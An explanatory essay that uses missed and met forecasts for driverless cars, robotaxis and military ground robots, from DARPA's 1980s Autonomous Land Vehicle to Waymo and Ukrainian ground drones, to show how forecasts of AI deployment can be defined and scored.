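# What missed forecasts for autonomous ground vehicles teach about forecasting AI deployment

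## What counts as an autonomous vehicle, and as a failed forecast?

An autonomous ground vehicle is a land vehicle that senses its surroundings and steers itself for at least part of a task. Examples include a driverless taxi and an army robot that chooses its own route across a field. Since the 1980s, armies, legislatures, car makers and technology companies have set dates for such vehicles, and most of those dates were missed.

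Driverless taxis arrived after decades of delay. In September 2026, Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). People forecasting how fast other AI systems will come into use can learn from both the delay and the arrival, but they first have to know what sort of machine each forecast described and what event would have made the forecast true.

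### How the vehicle drives itself

The work falls into four steps, which the vehicle's computer repeats continuously: sensing, locating itself, planning and control.

Autonomous vehicles sense their surroundings with several instruments that have different strengths. Waymo explains that the lidar on its cars sends out millions of laser pulses and times their return to build a three-dimensional picture. Cameras pick out traffic lights and roadworks from hundreds of metres away, and radar measures distance and speed even in rain, fog or snow. Software then uses the raw data to identify pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and other objects.

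Satellite positioning can drop out, so the vehicle needs a more reliable way to locate itself. Waymo's cars do this by matching live sensor data against a detailed map that includes kerbs and crosswalks. The company therefore has to map each new area before it can carry passengers there.

The planning software predicts where everyone else on the road will be over the next several seconds, then picks a lane, a speed and a path. The control software turns that path into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes.

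For more than two decades engineers built these functions as separate modules. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) say modular systems are easy to debug but brittle in city traffic, where no team can write a rule for every rare situation. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that engineers may tune a perception module to score well on detection measures that have little bearing on planning. By 2024 and 2025 developers were moving to "end-to-end" systems, which learn every step from sensor data to driving commands together. Forecasts with earlier deadlines mostly concerned modular systems.

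### Help from a distance

A vehicle with nobody aboard may still have a human driver, who in teleoperation controls it from a distance and makes every decision. Armies use the term unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) for any military land vehicle with nobody aboard, whether or not it has any autonomy. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), a study for the US Army, placed UGVs on a range from fully teleoperated to fully autonomous, and noted that small teleoperated ones were already in wide use. An army could therefore meet a target for "unmanned" vehicles with teleoperated ones alone.

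In remote assistance, unlike remote driving, the vehicle drives itself and a distant person advises it or helps it when it is stuck. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee that wrote the industry's standard definitions, gave the example of a double-parked vehicle blocking the lane, where the only way past crosses a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. It is remote driving if someone in the operations centre steers the car round with a joystick, but remote assistance if the person sends an instruction and the car carries out the manoeuvre.

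Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 driverless taxis, or one person for every 43 vehicles. That is too few people to drive a busy fleet remotely. But the ratio doesn't show how often the staff step in, and seven companies, including Waymo, declined to disclose that figure for the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

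The line between remote assistance and remote driving is also less clear in practice than in the definition. Tesla told Markey that its staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo told him that it had never used remote driving, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some Waymo staff could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour, but the company said this had happened only in training. Remote advice can also do harm. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. A robotaxi, usually defined as a vehicle that carries paying passengers with no driver inside, may have all of these kinds of remote support.

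### Levels of automation, and the conditions attached to them

The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering association, whose document J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and takes over at any moment |
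| 3 | Does all the driving in stated conditions | Takes over when the system requests it |
| 4 | Does all the driving in stated conditions, and brings the vehicle to a safe stop if something fails | Nothing |
| 5 | Does the same in all conditions | Nothing |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most for forecasts of driverless cars. When something goes wrong, a Level 4 car must always be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, meaning a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. A Level 3 car may be able to pull over by itself where there is a hard shoulder, but it may need a human on a bridge without one, and that possibility keeps it at Level 3. The full text of the standard, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, in the iTeh Standards catalogue, lets a Level 4 vehicle accept a remote driver, provided that it can manage without one.

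A level describes how the designers intended to divide the driving between the person and the system, not how well the vehicle drives. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) also assigns the level to the feature in use, so one car can operate at Level 2 on a city street and Level 4 in a car park.

Wendling said there is "no such thing as Level 2-Plus", but the industry kept using such labels. Nebot and Berrio Perez use "L2++" for products such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can drive an entire trip but requires the person behind the wheel to keep watch. That requirement makes the product Level 2 under J3016, so it does not fulfil a forecast of driverless cars, whatever it is called.

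Levels 3 and 4 depend on "stated conditions", meaning the places, weather, speeds and road types in which a system is meant to work. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, a developer has to show that the vehicle operates safely inside the domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A developer who cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough may have to restrict the domain further.

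A company can reach Level 4 sooner by shrinking the domain in which its vehicles operate, which makes forecasts hard to score. A shuttle on one closed campus and a taxi that covers a whole city at night can both be Level 4, so "Level 4 by 2020" is nearly meaningless unless the forecast specifies the domain.

### Four kinds of dated statement

Predictions, plans, legislated targets and engineering estimates should be scored differently, but people often score them the same way. The National Research Council's 2002 study is a good example to start with because its opening pages contain three of the four.

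According to the study, Congress had mandated that at least one of every three future Army systems be unmanned. This target was an instruction rather than a forecast. Legislators can vote for a target without believing that anyone will meet it, and may set it high on purpose, so a miss is weak evidence about anyone's judgement of the technology.

The Army planned to field unmanned vehicles as early as 2010 with its Future Combat Systems, a programme to replace heavy armour with a lighter force. Nebot and Berrio Perez list several car makers that plan to introduce supervised end-to-end driving from 2026. Plans like these can fail because the engineering fails, managers change their minds or the money goes elsewhere. A plan may also be meant to attract investors or hold a team together, so its public date can be earlier than the one the planners privately expect.

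The study's committee then gave its own dates for four example vehicles, from a small robot that searches tunnels to a team of armed robots that hunts targets. It made these estimates from "a purely engineering perspective", assuming that each vehicle would build on the work done for the previous one and that the Army would fill every gap in capability on time, which would require steady funding and staffing. The committee called its dates optimistic and doubted that the technology could keep pace with the Army's schedule, so it would be wrong to record the study as predicting robots in 2010.

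An engineering estimate of this sort is conditional, and a forecaster has to supply the missing half. Write C for "the assumed support arrives". Then

P(on time) = P(C) × P(on time | C) + P(not C) × P(on time | not C).

Suppose engineers give themselves a 70% chance of meeting a target date with full support and no chance without it, and the chance of full support is 30%. They then meet the date with probability 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%. Even if their 70% estimate is accurate, they will miss the date about four times in five. The condition can also become an excuse, because they can blame any miss on the budget. A fair scorer first checks whether the engineers got full support, then judges the date.

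A prediction in the strict sense is a claim about what will happen, taking into account funding, politics and changes of mind. For example, the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), written with Boston Consulting Group, forecast that about 4% of new personal cars sold in 2035 will have Level 4 capability, or 7.5% if breakthroughs come early. It named unfavourable regulation as the largest risk that could lower the share.

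Some statements are both plans and predictions, such as a chief executive's announcement that driverless taxis will launch next year. It seems fair to score such an announcement as a prediction if it tells the public what they will be able to use.

### From a demonstration to a large share of driving

The date in a forecast may refer to any of five events, and years can separate them.

A demonstration shows that a vehicle can perform a task at a time and on a route its builders choose, often with an engineer aboard. J3016's definition of driverless operation covers driving with nobody aboard, and also driving with passengers as long as none of them has the job of driving or taking over.

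A paid public service is one where ordinary people can buy a ride, but it can have two start dates in the same city, one for people on a waiting list and one for everyone. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported on 2 September that Waymo was gradually admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa from a list of people who had signed up. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gives 14 October as the date when anyone in San Diego or Tampa could first download the app and hail a car.

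The next stage is use in many places, and Waymo's service reached 14 cities with the September openings. Autonomous vehicles are much further from doing a large share of all driving. The World Economic Forum expects large numbers of robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, but it also expects 96% of new personal cars sold that year to lack Level 4 capability. The autonomous share of all personal cars on the road would be below 4%, because new cars replace old ones slowly.

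### Why readiness levels do not settle the matter

Defence programmes often report progress in technology readiness levels (TRLs), which rate a technology's maturity from 1 to 9. NASA created them in the 1970s for space technology, according to the Niskanen Center's *Innovation Policy* (2026). In the National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels*, basic principles have been observed at level 1; a component works in the laboratory at level 4; a prototype works in a relevant environment at level 6; the completed system has been tested and demonstrated at level 8; and the system is in operation at level 9.

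Technology readiness levels (TRLs) are less exact than they look because their definitions vary. For the National Research Council, TRL 6 meant that a component or subsystem had worked in a relevant environment. The US Government Accountability Office's *TRA Guide* describes the same level as a demonstration of a system. "TRL 6 by 2006" could therefore mean a working sensor or a working vehicle. The difference is large, because the Council expected much integration work to remain even after every separate technology had reached TRL 6, and thought this work would probably be the hardest technical problem.

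TRLs track demonstrations and, at the upper levels, operation. They do not measure paid public service, use in many places or a large share of driving, and no level requires a permit to operate in a second city or a fleet that earns back its cost. An organisation can reach level 9 with one machine; GAO points out that NASA may build a single product and never make another. The levels also have no dates attached, and GAO states that a readiness assessment does not judge whether a programme can meet its cost, schedule or performance goals.

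The US Department of Energy built a companion scale for this reason. Its *Adoption Readiness Levels* cover 17 further risks, including price, supply chains, regulation and the availability of workers. A robotaxi in paid service has presumably passed level 9 on the older scale, but reaching that level doesn't guarantee that a vehicle will ever carry a paying passenger.

### One forecast, five verdicts

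One hypothetical forecast is "self-driving cars will be available in many places by 2020". We generously read "by 2020" as the end of that year and take "many places" to mean ten cities.

| Event meant | When it happened | Verdict | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demonstration | By 2016 | True | None |
| Driving with nobody aboard to drive | By October 2020 | True | None |
| A paid public service | October 2020 | True, barely | None |
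| Use in ten cities | By September 2026 | Late | At most 5 years 8 months |
| A large share of all driving | Not by December 2026 | Unfulfilled | Almost 6 years so far |

The 2016 entry is a system from the chip maker NVIDIA. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, it learned to steer from camera images alone, in fairly simple highway driving. Both October 2020 entries are based on Waymo's first driverless service for the general public, in part of the Phoenix area. If the speaker had meant the start of 2020, that service would have been nine months late. If "available" meant that a private buyer could own a car and not have to watch the road, the forecast is still unfulfilled for the ordinary car market, since the World Economic Forum expects Level 4 to be a niche in personal cars even in 2035.

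Slip is the time between an event's predicted date and its actual date. If the event has not happened yet, we know only the minimum slip, which grows every day. Leaving such cases out of an average makes the delays look shorter than they are.

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how a new case will turn out. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that set. If three of twenty dated promises came true on time, the base rate of on-time promises is 15%. Two scorers can get very different base rates from the same twenty promises if one counts demonstrations and the other counts paid services, and this choice can also change how accurate a forecaster appears.

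## What did armies expect of ground robots, and what did they get?

In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military, set speed targets for a self-driving vehicle. Congress, the Army and the National Research Council later added their own dates, the latest of which was 2025. All the dates have passed, so we can compare them with what happened.

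### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

DARPA hoped its Autonomous Land Vehicle, part of a computing research programme, would show military customers what the research was good for. The vehicle had to drive on and off roads with all its computers on board. DARPA wanted it to reach 10 km/h on roads in 1985 and 80 km/h by 1990. Off-road driving was to begin in 1987 at up to 5 km/h and reach 10 km/h by 1989.

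These targets were bold for their time. In the late 1970s, Hans Moravec at Stanford built a robot cart that needed about ten minutes to compute each one-metre move. Outdoors, it went about 15 metres before shadows disrupted its navigation, according to the historical appendix to the National Research Council's 2002 study.

DARPA's contractors used an eight-wheeled all-terrain vehicle with a shelter on top for generators and computers. Software identified the road by its colour in camera images, and engineers had to retune it by hand for different roads and conditions. A laser scanner checked for obstacles up to 20 metres ahead twice a second.

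In 1985 the vehicle averaged 3 km/h over one kilometre, roughly a thousand times faster than earlier robots but less than a third of the target speed. It reached 10 km/h over a four-kilometre run in 1986, a year late. In 1987 it peaked at 20 km/h and steered round obstacles the team had placed on the road, a year later than DARPA had wanted. The programme then turned to cross-country driving, and the vehicle got no closer to 80 km/h.

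The vehicle could hardly have driven safely at 80 km/h with that scanner. At that speed it would cover the scanner's 20-metre range in 0.9 seconds, which leaves time for fewer than two scans between an obstacle coming into range and the collision.

The off-road results look better against the plan. In August 1987 the vehicle made the first cross-country run by a robot using its own sensors. In trials over the next year or so, it drove at 3.5 to 5 km/h among gullies, scrub oak and rock outcrops, and completed about 75% of its runs. The top of that speed range roughly meets the 1987 target, if we overlook the failed runs. The team had also picked routes without obstacles too small for the sensors to detect. The trials never reached the 10 km/h that DARPA wanted by 1989, which was the speed at which a person drove a pickup truck over the same course.

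Meanwhile, Carnegie Mellon University was developing ALVINN, a small neural network, which is a program that learns from examples instead of following rules that an engineer writes. From examples of a person driving, it learned how to steer and which features of the scene mattered. It came too late for DARPA's vehicle, but by 1991 it had driven on roads at over 80 km/h, passing the target speed about a year after the target date. The Bundeswehr University in Munich had already reached 100 km/h on the autobahn before its project ended in 1989. However, shadows, puddles or dirt over the road markings could disrupt the German system, and it did not detect obstacles.

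DARPA's forecast for 1990 was nearly right about speed, but no army had a robot it could send ahead to scout. In the early 1990s road-following software still needed daylight, dry weather, gentle curves and clear road edges. Off-road systems could detect isolated obstacles two or three feet high but had great trouble with ditches. Nobody had yet worked on recognising tree lines and other features that matter for staying hidden. The speed targets did not measure any of these abilities, all of which a scout needs.

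### One-third of combat vehicles by 2015

In October 2000 a much broader target became law. Section 220 of the U.S. Congress' *Floyd D. Spence National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001* (2000) made it "a goal of the Armed Forces" to field enough remotely controlled machines that one-third of the deep strike aircraft fleet would be unmanned by 2010, and one-third of operational ground combat vehicles by 2015.

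The target had little legal force, because Congress called it a goal and attached no penalty for missing it. The binding parts of the section covered reporting and funding. The Secretary of Defense had to report by 31 January 2001 on demonstration schedules and on costs up to 2030. DARPA also received $100 million that it could spend only on its joint programmes with the armed services to demonstrate unmanned combat aircraft and ground vehicles.

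The definitions at the end of the section matter more for scoring. Congress counted a vehicle as unmanned whether it was autonomous, semi-autonomous or remotely controlled, so the Army could have met the goal without any self-driving vehicles. "Operational ground combat vehicles" meant only those that the Army bought through Future Combat Systems. The Pentagon cancelled that programme in 2009 before fielding its combat vehicles, so the one-third goal, read literally, ended up applying to no vehicles.

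Later writers rarely kept to this wording. The National Research Council called the goal a mandate and applied it to one of every three future Army systems. National Defense, a trade magazine, described it as one-third of the Army's vehicles "by the end of the decade". An article carried by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, put it at 30% of all Army vehicles within 15 years. Anyone building a reference class from these accounts would find several different targets, none of them the one Congress passed.

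Most people took the goal to cover one-third of America's ground combat vehicles, and on that reading it failed. The Army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, admitted before the deadline that the service would fall well short. In Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*, she called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically too difficult.

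Versprille's *Army still determining best Use for driverless vehicles* reports that money and purpose were also problems. Shyu said that since 2011 the Army's account for research and new equipment had shrunk twice as fast as its total budget. Other officials said that nobody had fully spelled out what autonomous ground vehicles were for. Bryan McVeigh, an Army project manager, said, "We haven't proved that the juice is worth the squeeze yet."

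The explanation that the target was unrealistic is fairly believable, even though officials who miss a target have an obvious reason to give it. The National Research Council had warned the Army about unclear requirements in 2002, long before the deadline. RoboticsTomorrow's *Deadline Is Here for 2001 Congressional Mandate to DoD* (2015) says Congress renewed its request in 2006 and 2008 and required progress reports. The article is a press release from a vendor, Kairos Autonomi, whose chief executive insisted that the technology "exists today". He was right about remotely driven vehicles, but a working machine was only one of the things the Army said it lacked.

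### The dates in the 2002 study

The Army wanted a National Research Council committee to estimate when the technology for unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) would be ready, but the Army had not decided what the vehicles were supposed to do. So the committee divided them into four classes and invented an example of each.

The Searcher is a small robot that explores buildings and tunnels while a person drives it remotely. The Donkey carries supplies for a small unit, either following a leader or going ahead on a route it chooses. The Wingman works alongside crewed vehicles and can complete a mission, such as scouting or guarding an outpost, without further guidance. The Hunter-Killer is a team of robots that finds and attacks targets, exchanging information and orders with the rest of the force over a network.

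The steps between these classes were large. The committee wanted the Donkey to avoid obstacles, including ditches, at 40 km/h off road, by day or night, with one person supervising five robots. DARPA's vehicle had managed 5 km/h by day. The Wingman had to do the same at 100 km/h and the Hunter-Killer at 120 km/h, while telling friendly vehicles from hostile ones.

In the committee's timeline, the technology for the Searcher would reach technology readiness level (TRL) 6 in fiscal year 2005, for the Donkey in 2009, for the Wingman in 2015 and for the Hunter-Killer in 2025. An Army task force had reached very similar dates in early 2002. It thought the Army could add a vehicle of the Donkey's class to Future Combat Systems by 2009 and one of the Hunter-Killer's class by 2025. This agreement is weaker evidence because the task force included the committee's chair and three of its members.

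The matching years also describe different events. The committee predicted when technology would reach TRL 6, which a single component can do, while the task force predicted when whole vehicles would join a fighting force. The National Research Council estimated that rewriting and testing the software would add three or more years before a vehicle could be fielded. By that estimate, a Donkey at TRL 6 in 2009 would reach soldiers in 2012 at the earliest, and a Hunter-Killer in 2028. But the committee also wrote that its schedule could lead to a Hunter-Killer joining Future Combat Systems in 2025, so a careful reader could conclude either date.

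The committee's optimistic dates depended on steady support and on the Army knowing from the outset what it wanted the Hunter-Killer to do. They also left out parallel work on engines, communications and each vehicle's mission equipment. More than a decade later, by Versprille's account, the Army was still working out what such vehicles were for, so at least one of these conditions was not met. A missed date here is therefore only weak evidence that the engineers misjudged the technology.

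Some of the committee's more pessimistic statements have proved more accurate. The committee found no evidence that the perception systems of 2002 could support a militarily useful cross-country drive under combat conditions. It expected each vehicle to need about four or more people to operate and maintain it unless perception and tactical skills improved, and it expected the ratio to approach one person per vehicle only in 2025 or later. It also thought total autonomy was unlikely even in the long run and advised the Army not to aim for it.

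### How the dates turned out

The Searcher's class arrived on time. The committee thought basic remotely driven vehicles already existed in 2002, and US forces were using them in war by 2004. Most of those robots dealt with bombs instead of searching tunnels, but the committee had listed bomb disposal as another use.

Vehicles of the Donkey's class took much longer. The Army began looking at convoys of driverless trucks that follow a leader when insurgents started attacking its supply lines in Iraq. According to National Defense, the trucks covered tens of thousands of miles in trials through desert, forest, rain and snow, but had not been used in combat after more than ten years of development. Defense Daily's *Army reassessing two unmanned ground vehicle programs* reports that the Army was "unhappy" with the projected cost and schedule of both the follower trucks and a smaller equipment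 carrier. Shift Magazine's *Military working to make its autonomous technology smarter* (2019) noted that by July 2019 the Army had resupply trucks that could follow a leader or run by remote control. If those trucks count, the class was up to ten years late, but their task was easier than that of the committee's Donkey, which had to find its way across country at speed.

The Wingman probably missed its 2015 date. That April, the U.S. Army's *Army looks toward fully autonomous tactical vehicle* (2015) described such a vehicle as something the Army was still working toward. Four years later, Shift Magazine found no fully autonomous systems in military use. The miss is not certain because the forecast was for a demonstration, and a technology can reach TRL 6 without entering service.

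The Hunter-Killer, a team of robots that hunts targets by itself, was due by the end of September 2025. The Army probably didn't finish it on time, because that December it was reconsidering its whole approach to ground autonomy. Its chief technology officer, Alex Miller, told Breaking Defense (2025) that it might drop some programmes. The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle programme, which began in 2019, had also changed course in May 2025 because of complexity and rising costs, according to IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*.

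| Expectation | Due | What happened | Slip by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle: 10 km/h on roads | 1985 | Reached in 1986 | About 1 year |
| Autonomous Land Vehicle: 80 km/h on roads | 1990 | Peaked at 20 km/h; ALVINN passed 80 km/h by 1991 | Never met; about 1 year if ALVINN counts |
| Autonomous Land Vehicle: 5 km/h off road | 1987 | 3.5 to 5 km/h in trials from August 1987 | Little or none |
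| Autonomous Land Vehicle: 10 km/h off road | 1989 | 5 km/h at best | Never met |
| One-third of US ground combat vehicles unmanned | 2015 | Army fell well short | Almost 11 years so far |
| Future Combat Systems in service | 2010 | Pentagon cancelled it in 2009 | Never met |
| Searcher class at TRL 6 | 2005 | Remotely driven robots at war by 2004 | None |
| Donkey class at TRL 6 | 2009 | Follower trucks in Army hands by 2019 | Up to 10 years |
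| Wingman class at TRL 6 | 2015 | No fully autonomous system in the field in 2019 | Probably 11 years so far |
| Hunter-Killer class at TRL 6 | 2025 | Army still rethinking ground autonomy in December 2025 | Probably over 1 year so far |
| Robotic Combat Vehicle in three sizes | Begun in 2019 | Army changed course in May 2025 | Not scored |

Ten of these expectations have due dates, and two came true more or less on time, a base rate of 20%. I would not put much weight on that figure, because four of the ten come from one DARPA plan and four from one committee, so they are far from independent. It is more useful to look at the two that succeeded. One was DARPA's off-road target for 1987, the first and slowest of its off-road steps. The other was the Searcher, the only one of the committee's vehicles that a person drives throughout.

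### What soldiers received

The first ground robots to reach soldiers in large numbers were remotely driven machines for dealing with bombs. In 2004 the US military ordered 162 robots, more than any single company could make, so five vendors supplied them in several configurations, according to the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office's *Ground Robots in War* (2006).

The number of robots then grew quickly. In Shephard Media's *AUVSI 2015* (2015), Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Dring, the Army's programme manager for UGVs, said the Army had fielded thousands during the war in Afghanistan. About 800 had been destroyed in combat, and Dring said each loss represented a soldier who was not killed or injured. That estimate is probably too high, since a commander may send a robot where he would never have sent a person, but even a much lower figure would justify the robots.

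Dring also said that the war had forced the Army to field many types of robot in a hurry, and by 2015 the Army was trying to standardise them. None of this followed the planned path from follower to wingman to hunter. Soldiers had an urgent, narrow problem, and a machine with a camera, an arm and a person at the controls was good enough to help.

Ukraine has since used ground robots on a far larger scale. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports that they completed 7,511 missions in January 2026 and over 30,000 in October. In November they completed 31,769, or more than 1,000 a day. *Более 200 тысяч миссий за 11 месяцев* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, puts the total for the first eleven months of the year at 203,019.

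Most of this work seems to be transport. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* attributes the total to Ukraine's defence ministry and describes the missions as supplying the front line and evacuating casualties. The committee had these jobs in mind for the Donkey, whose listed uses included supply convoys and medical evacuation. The monthly figures may not all count the same things, since UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* includes combat tasks in its figure for August. They also come from a government at war that wants to advertise its success. Still, small differences in counting can't explain the fourfold rise since January.

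Russia uses ground robots too, though the evidence comes from its enemy and is less consistent. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) reports that total for 2026 up to mid-September, including over 500 destroyed or disabled in August. By late November the claimed total had passed 4,000. But Vivdych's *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022. The count for eleven months can exceed the count for almost five years only if the two measure different things. For example, one may include every hit and the other only confirmed losses. Either way, Russia has evidently sent thousands of these vehicles to the front.

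Armed robots are the newest and least proven type of ground robot. In early November 2026, Russian sources described an attack near Lyman by 28 Ukrainian ground robots. Some carried automatic grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons and others were built to blow themselves up, according to Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. No soldiers went with them. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) writes that Russian drones defeated the attack, but expects later attempts to do better because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. That is a reasonable guess about supply, but it doesn't show whether armed robots can take a position that drones are defending, and this attack is evidence that they often can't.

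### Does remote control count?

An attack with no soldiers on the battlefield may still have a human driving each vehicle remotely. People probably drove most of Ukraine's ground robots this way, but the country's published mission totals do not separate those robots from the ones that steered themselves, so outsiders cannot calculate the share. The U.S. Army wrote in 2015 that people typically control unmanned vehicles remotely, and described autonomous vehicles as a step beyond that.

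Without the missing number, the headline could describe either an experiment or a working capability. If people drove 95% of the November missions remotely, about 1,600 were autonomous for at least part of the way. If they drove 70% remotely, about 9,500 were.

Remote control fulfils only some of the old forecasts. It qualifies under Section 220, because Congress included remote control in the goal, but the United States had too few such vehicles to meet that goal, and Ukrainian vehicles cannot make up the shortfall. Remote control also satisfies the forecast for the Searcher. It does not meet DARPA's targets, because the Autonomous Land Vehicle had to do all its computing on board, or the forecasts for the committee's other three classes, which had to navigate on their own.

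There is a good argument for judging the outcome more generously. The committee wanted ground robots mainly because they could save lives by taking over some of soldiers' most dangerous jobs. A remotely driven cart that brings ammunition to a trench does this just as well as one that drives itself. On this view, autonomy was only a means to that end, and a forecaster who insists on it gives too little credit to a success achieved in an unexpected way.

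The argument works for safety, but not for saving labour or operating without constant radio contact, which armies also hoped to do. A robot that needs its own remote driver moves a soldier out of danger without freeing him for other work, whereas the committee wanted one person to supervise five Donkeys. A remotely driven vehicle also needs a good connection the whole time, while one that steers itself can keep going when the signal drops. The committee warned that hills and other obstacles could break the link, and that an enemy could block it or even take control of the vehicle.

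I would score the predictions about delivery and autonomy separately. A 2002 forecast that robots would be carrying supplies to the front line by the mid-2020s was right. The Ukrainian missions can't confirm a forecast that the robots would drive themselves there until Ukraine reports whether people or software steered them.

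## What did companies promise for driverless cars and trucks, and what arrived?

Car makers advertised driverless travel long before anyone could build it. General Motors' Futurama exhibit at the 1939 New York World's Fair depicted a world twenty years ahead, where automated cars carried people from a modern city to vast suburbs. *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* (Rinehart, 2024) describes the Firebird II, a titanium concept car that the company built in the 1950s with a guidance system that followed an electric wire under the road. Congress revived the idea in 1991, when it told the Department of Transportation to have an automated road or test track running by 1997. A consortium that included General Motors met the deadline with a demonstration on a closed stretch of highway near San Diego, where some of the cars steered by magnets in the road surface. The department then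 withdrew its support, and no public automated highway followed.

### Fifteen dated promises

Since 2012 most companies have promised vehicles that drive on ordinary roads, without embedded wires or magnets. In the table below, "by 2020" means by the end of 2020, and "two years" means two years from the day the promise was made. If the promised event has not happened, the slip is measured from the promised date to December 2026, even if the company has cancelled the product.

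| Speaker and occasion | Event promised | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, at a bill signing, September 2012 | The public can use driverless cars | September 2017 | Waymo's driverless taxis opened to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 | 3 years |
| Nissan, company announcement, August 2013 | Several affordable self-driving models | 2020 | Nissan's cars still need a driver | Almost 6 years so far |
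| Chris Urmson, Google, press event, autumn 2015 | A self-driving car that people can buy | Autumn 2019 | Waymo sells rides, not cars | About 7 years so far |
| Wang Jing, Baidu, announcement, 2015 | Self-driving cars for Chinese consumers | 2020 | Baidu runs taxis instead | Almost 6 years so far |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, Fortune interview, December 2015 | Complete autonomy on any road in any conditions | December 2017 | Driverless Teslas run only inside set areas | Almost 9 years so far |
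| Mark Fields, Ford, press event, August 2016 | A mass-produced taxi without steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Ford never built it | Almost 5 years so far |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, online essay, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in fully autonomous cars | September 2021 | People still drive most of them | Over 5 years so far |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, press call, October 2016 | A demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York without a touch | 2017 | Tesla missed this date and a later one in 2018 | Almost 9 years so far |
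| Honda, press briefing, June 2017 | A Level 3 car on the market | 2020 | Honda released it in March 2021 | Under 3 months |
| General Motors, petition to the US safety regulator, January 2018 | A production car without steering wheel or pedals | 2019 | General Motors abandoned it | Almost 7 years so far |
| Waymo, company announcement, March 2018 | A self-driving taxi service for the public | 2018 | Opened in December 2018 to invited riders, with a person at the wheel; driverless and public in October 2020 | 1 year 9 months |
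| Waymo and Jaguar, company announcement, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars built for Waymo in two years | About 2022 | Waymo's whole fleet was about 3,000 in 2026 | Almost 4 years so far |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, investor event, April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | About 1,300 | Almost 6 years so far |
| Aurora, announcement to investors, July 2021 | Driverless trucks in commercial service | 2023 | Started in Texas in April 2025 | 1 year 4 months |
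| Elon Musk, Tesla, earnings call, April 2022 | Volume production of a taxi without steering wheel or pedals | 2024 | Slow production began in April 2026 | At least 1 year 3 months |

Read strictly, none of the fifteen promises came true on time. Five were met later, on average about a year and a half late, and the other ten are still unmet. Counting the delays so far on those ten, the median delay across all fifteen is Lyft's, at just over five years. The final median will be at least that long, because the delays on unmet promises can only grow.

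These fifteen promises are not a representative sample of everything companies said. Writers remember bold claims that failed, and eight of the fifteen came from two companies, Google (with Waymo) and Tesla. A forecaster therefore shouldn't conclude from them that a company's date has no chance of being right.

Honda came closest to keeping its promise because it promised much less. Gizmodo Australia praises the company for setting a reasonable target while its rivals set "wildly optimistic" ones. Honda's Level 3 car could drive itself only in slow highway traffic, and the company leased out just 100 of them, all in Japan. That nearly fulfilled the promise as worded, but anyone who read it in 2017 and expected Level 3 cars in ordinary showrooms would have been disappointed.

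### From a car to buy to a taxi to hail

Many early promises were about cars that anyone could own and take anywhere, but the companies that succeeded ended up selling rides inside a mapped area.

At the signing of California's testing law, Google's Sergey Brin said that employees would try the company's driverless cars within a year and that the public would have them several years later, according to Mountain View Voice (2012). At the time, the fleet had driven only about 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention, which Brin called "not good enough", and a person still had to drive through construction zones.

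According to MyJoyOnline, Urmson, who ran Google's project, told the 2015 TED conference that his son was due to take a driving test in four and a half years, and that the team was committed to making sure he wouldn't have to. That autumn a journalist asked Urmson when people could buy a self-driving car, and he again suggested about four years. Levin (2015), in *Google's self-driving cars are coming sooner than you think*, contrasted this with the view of most car executives, who thought a commercial autonomous car was at least a decade away. The executives were closer to the truth, as Google still had no car for sale in 2025.

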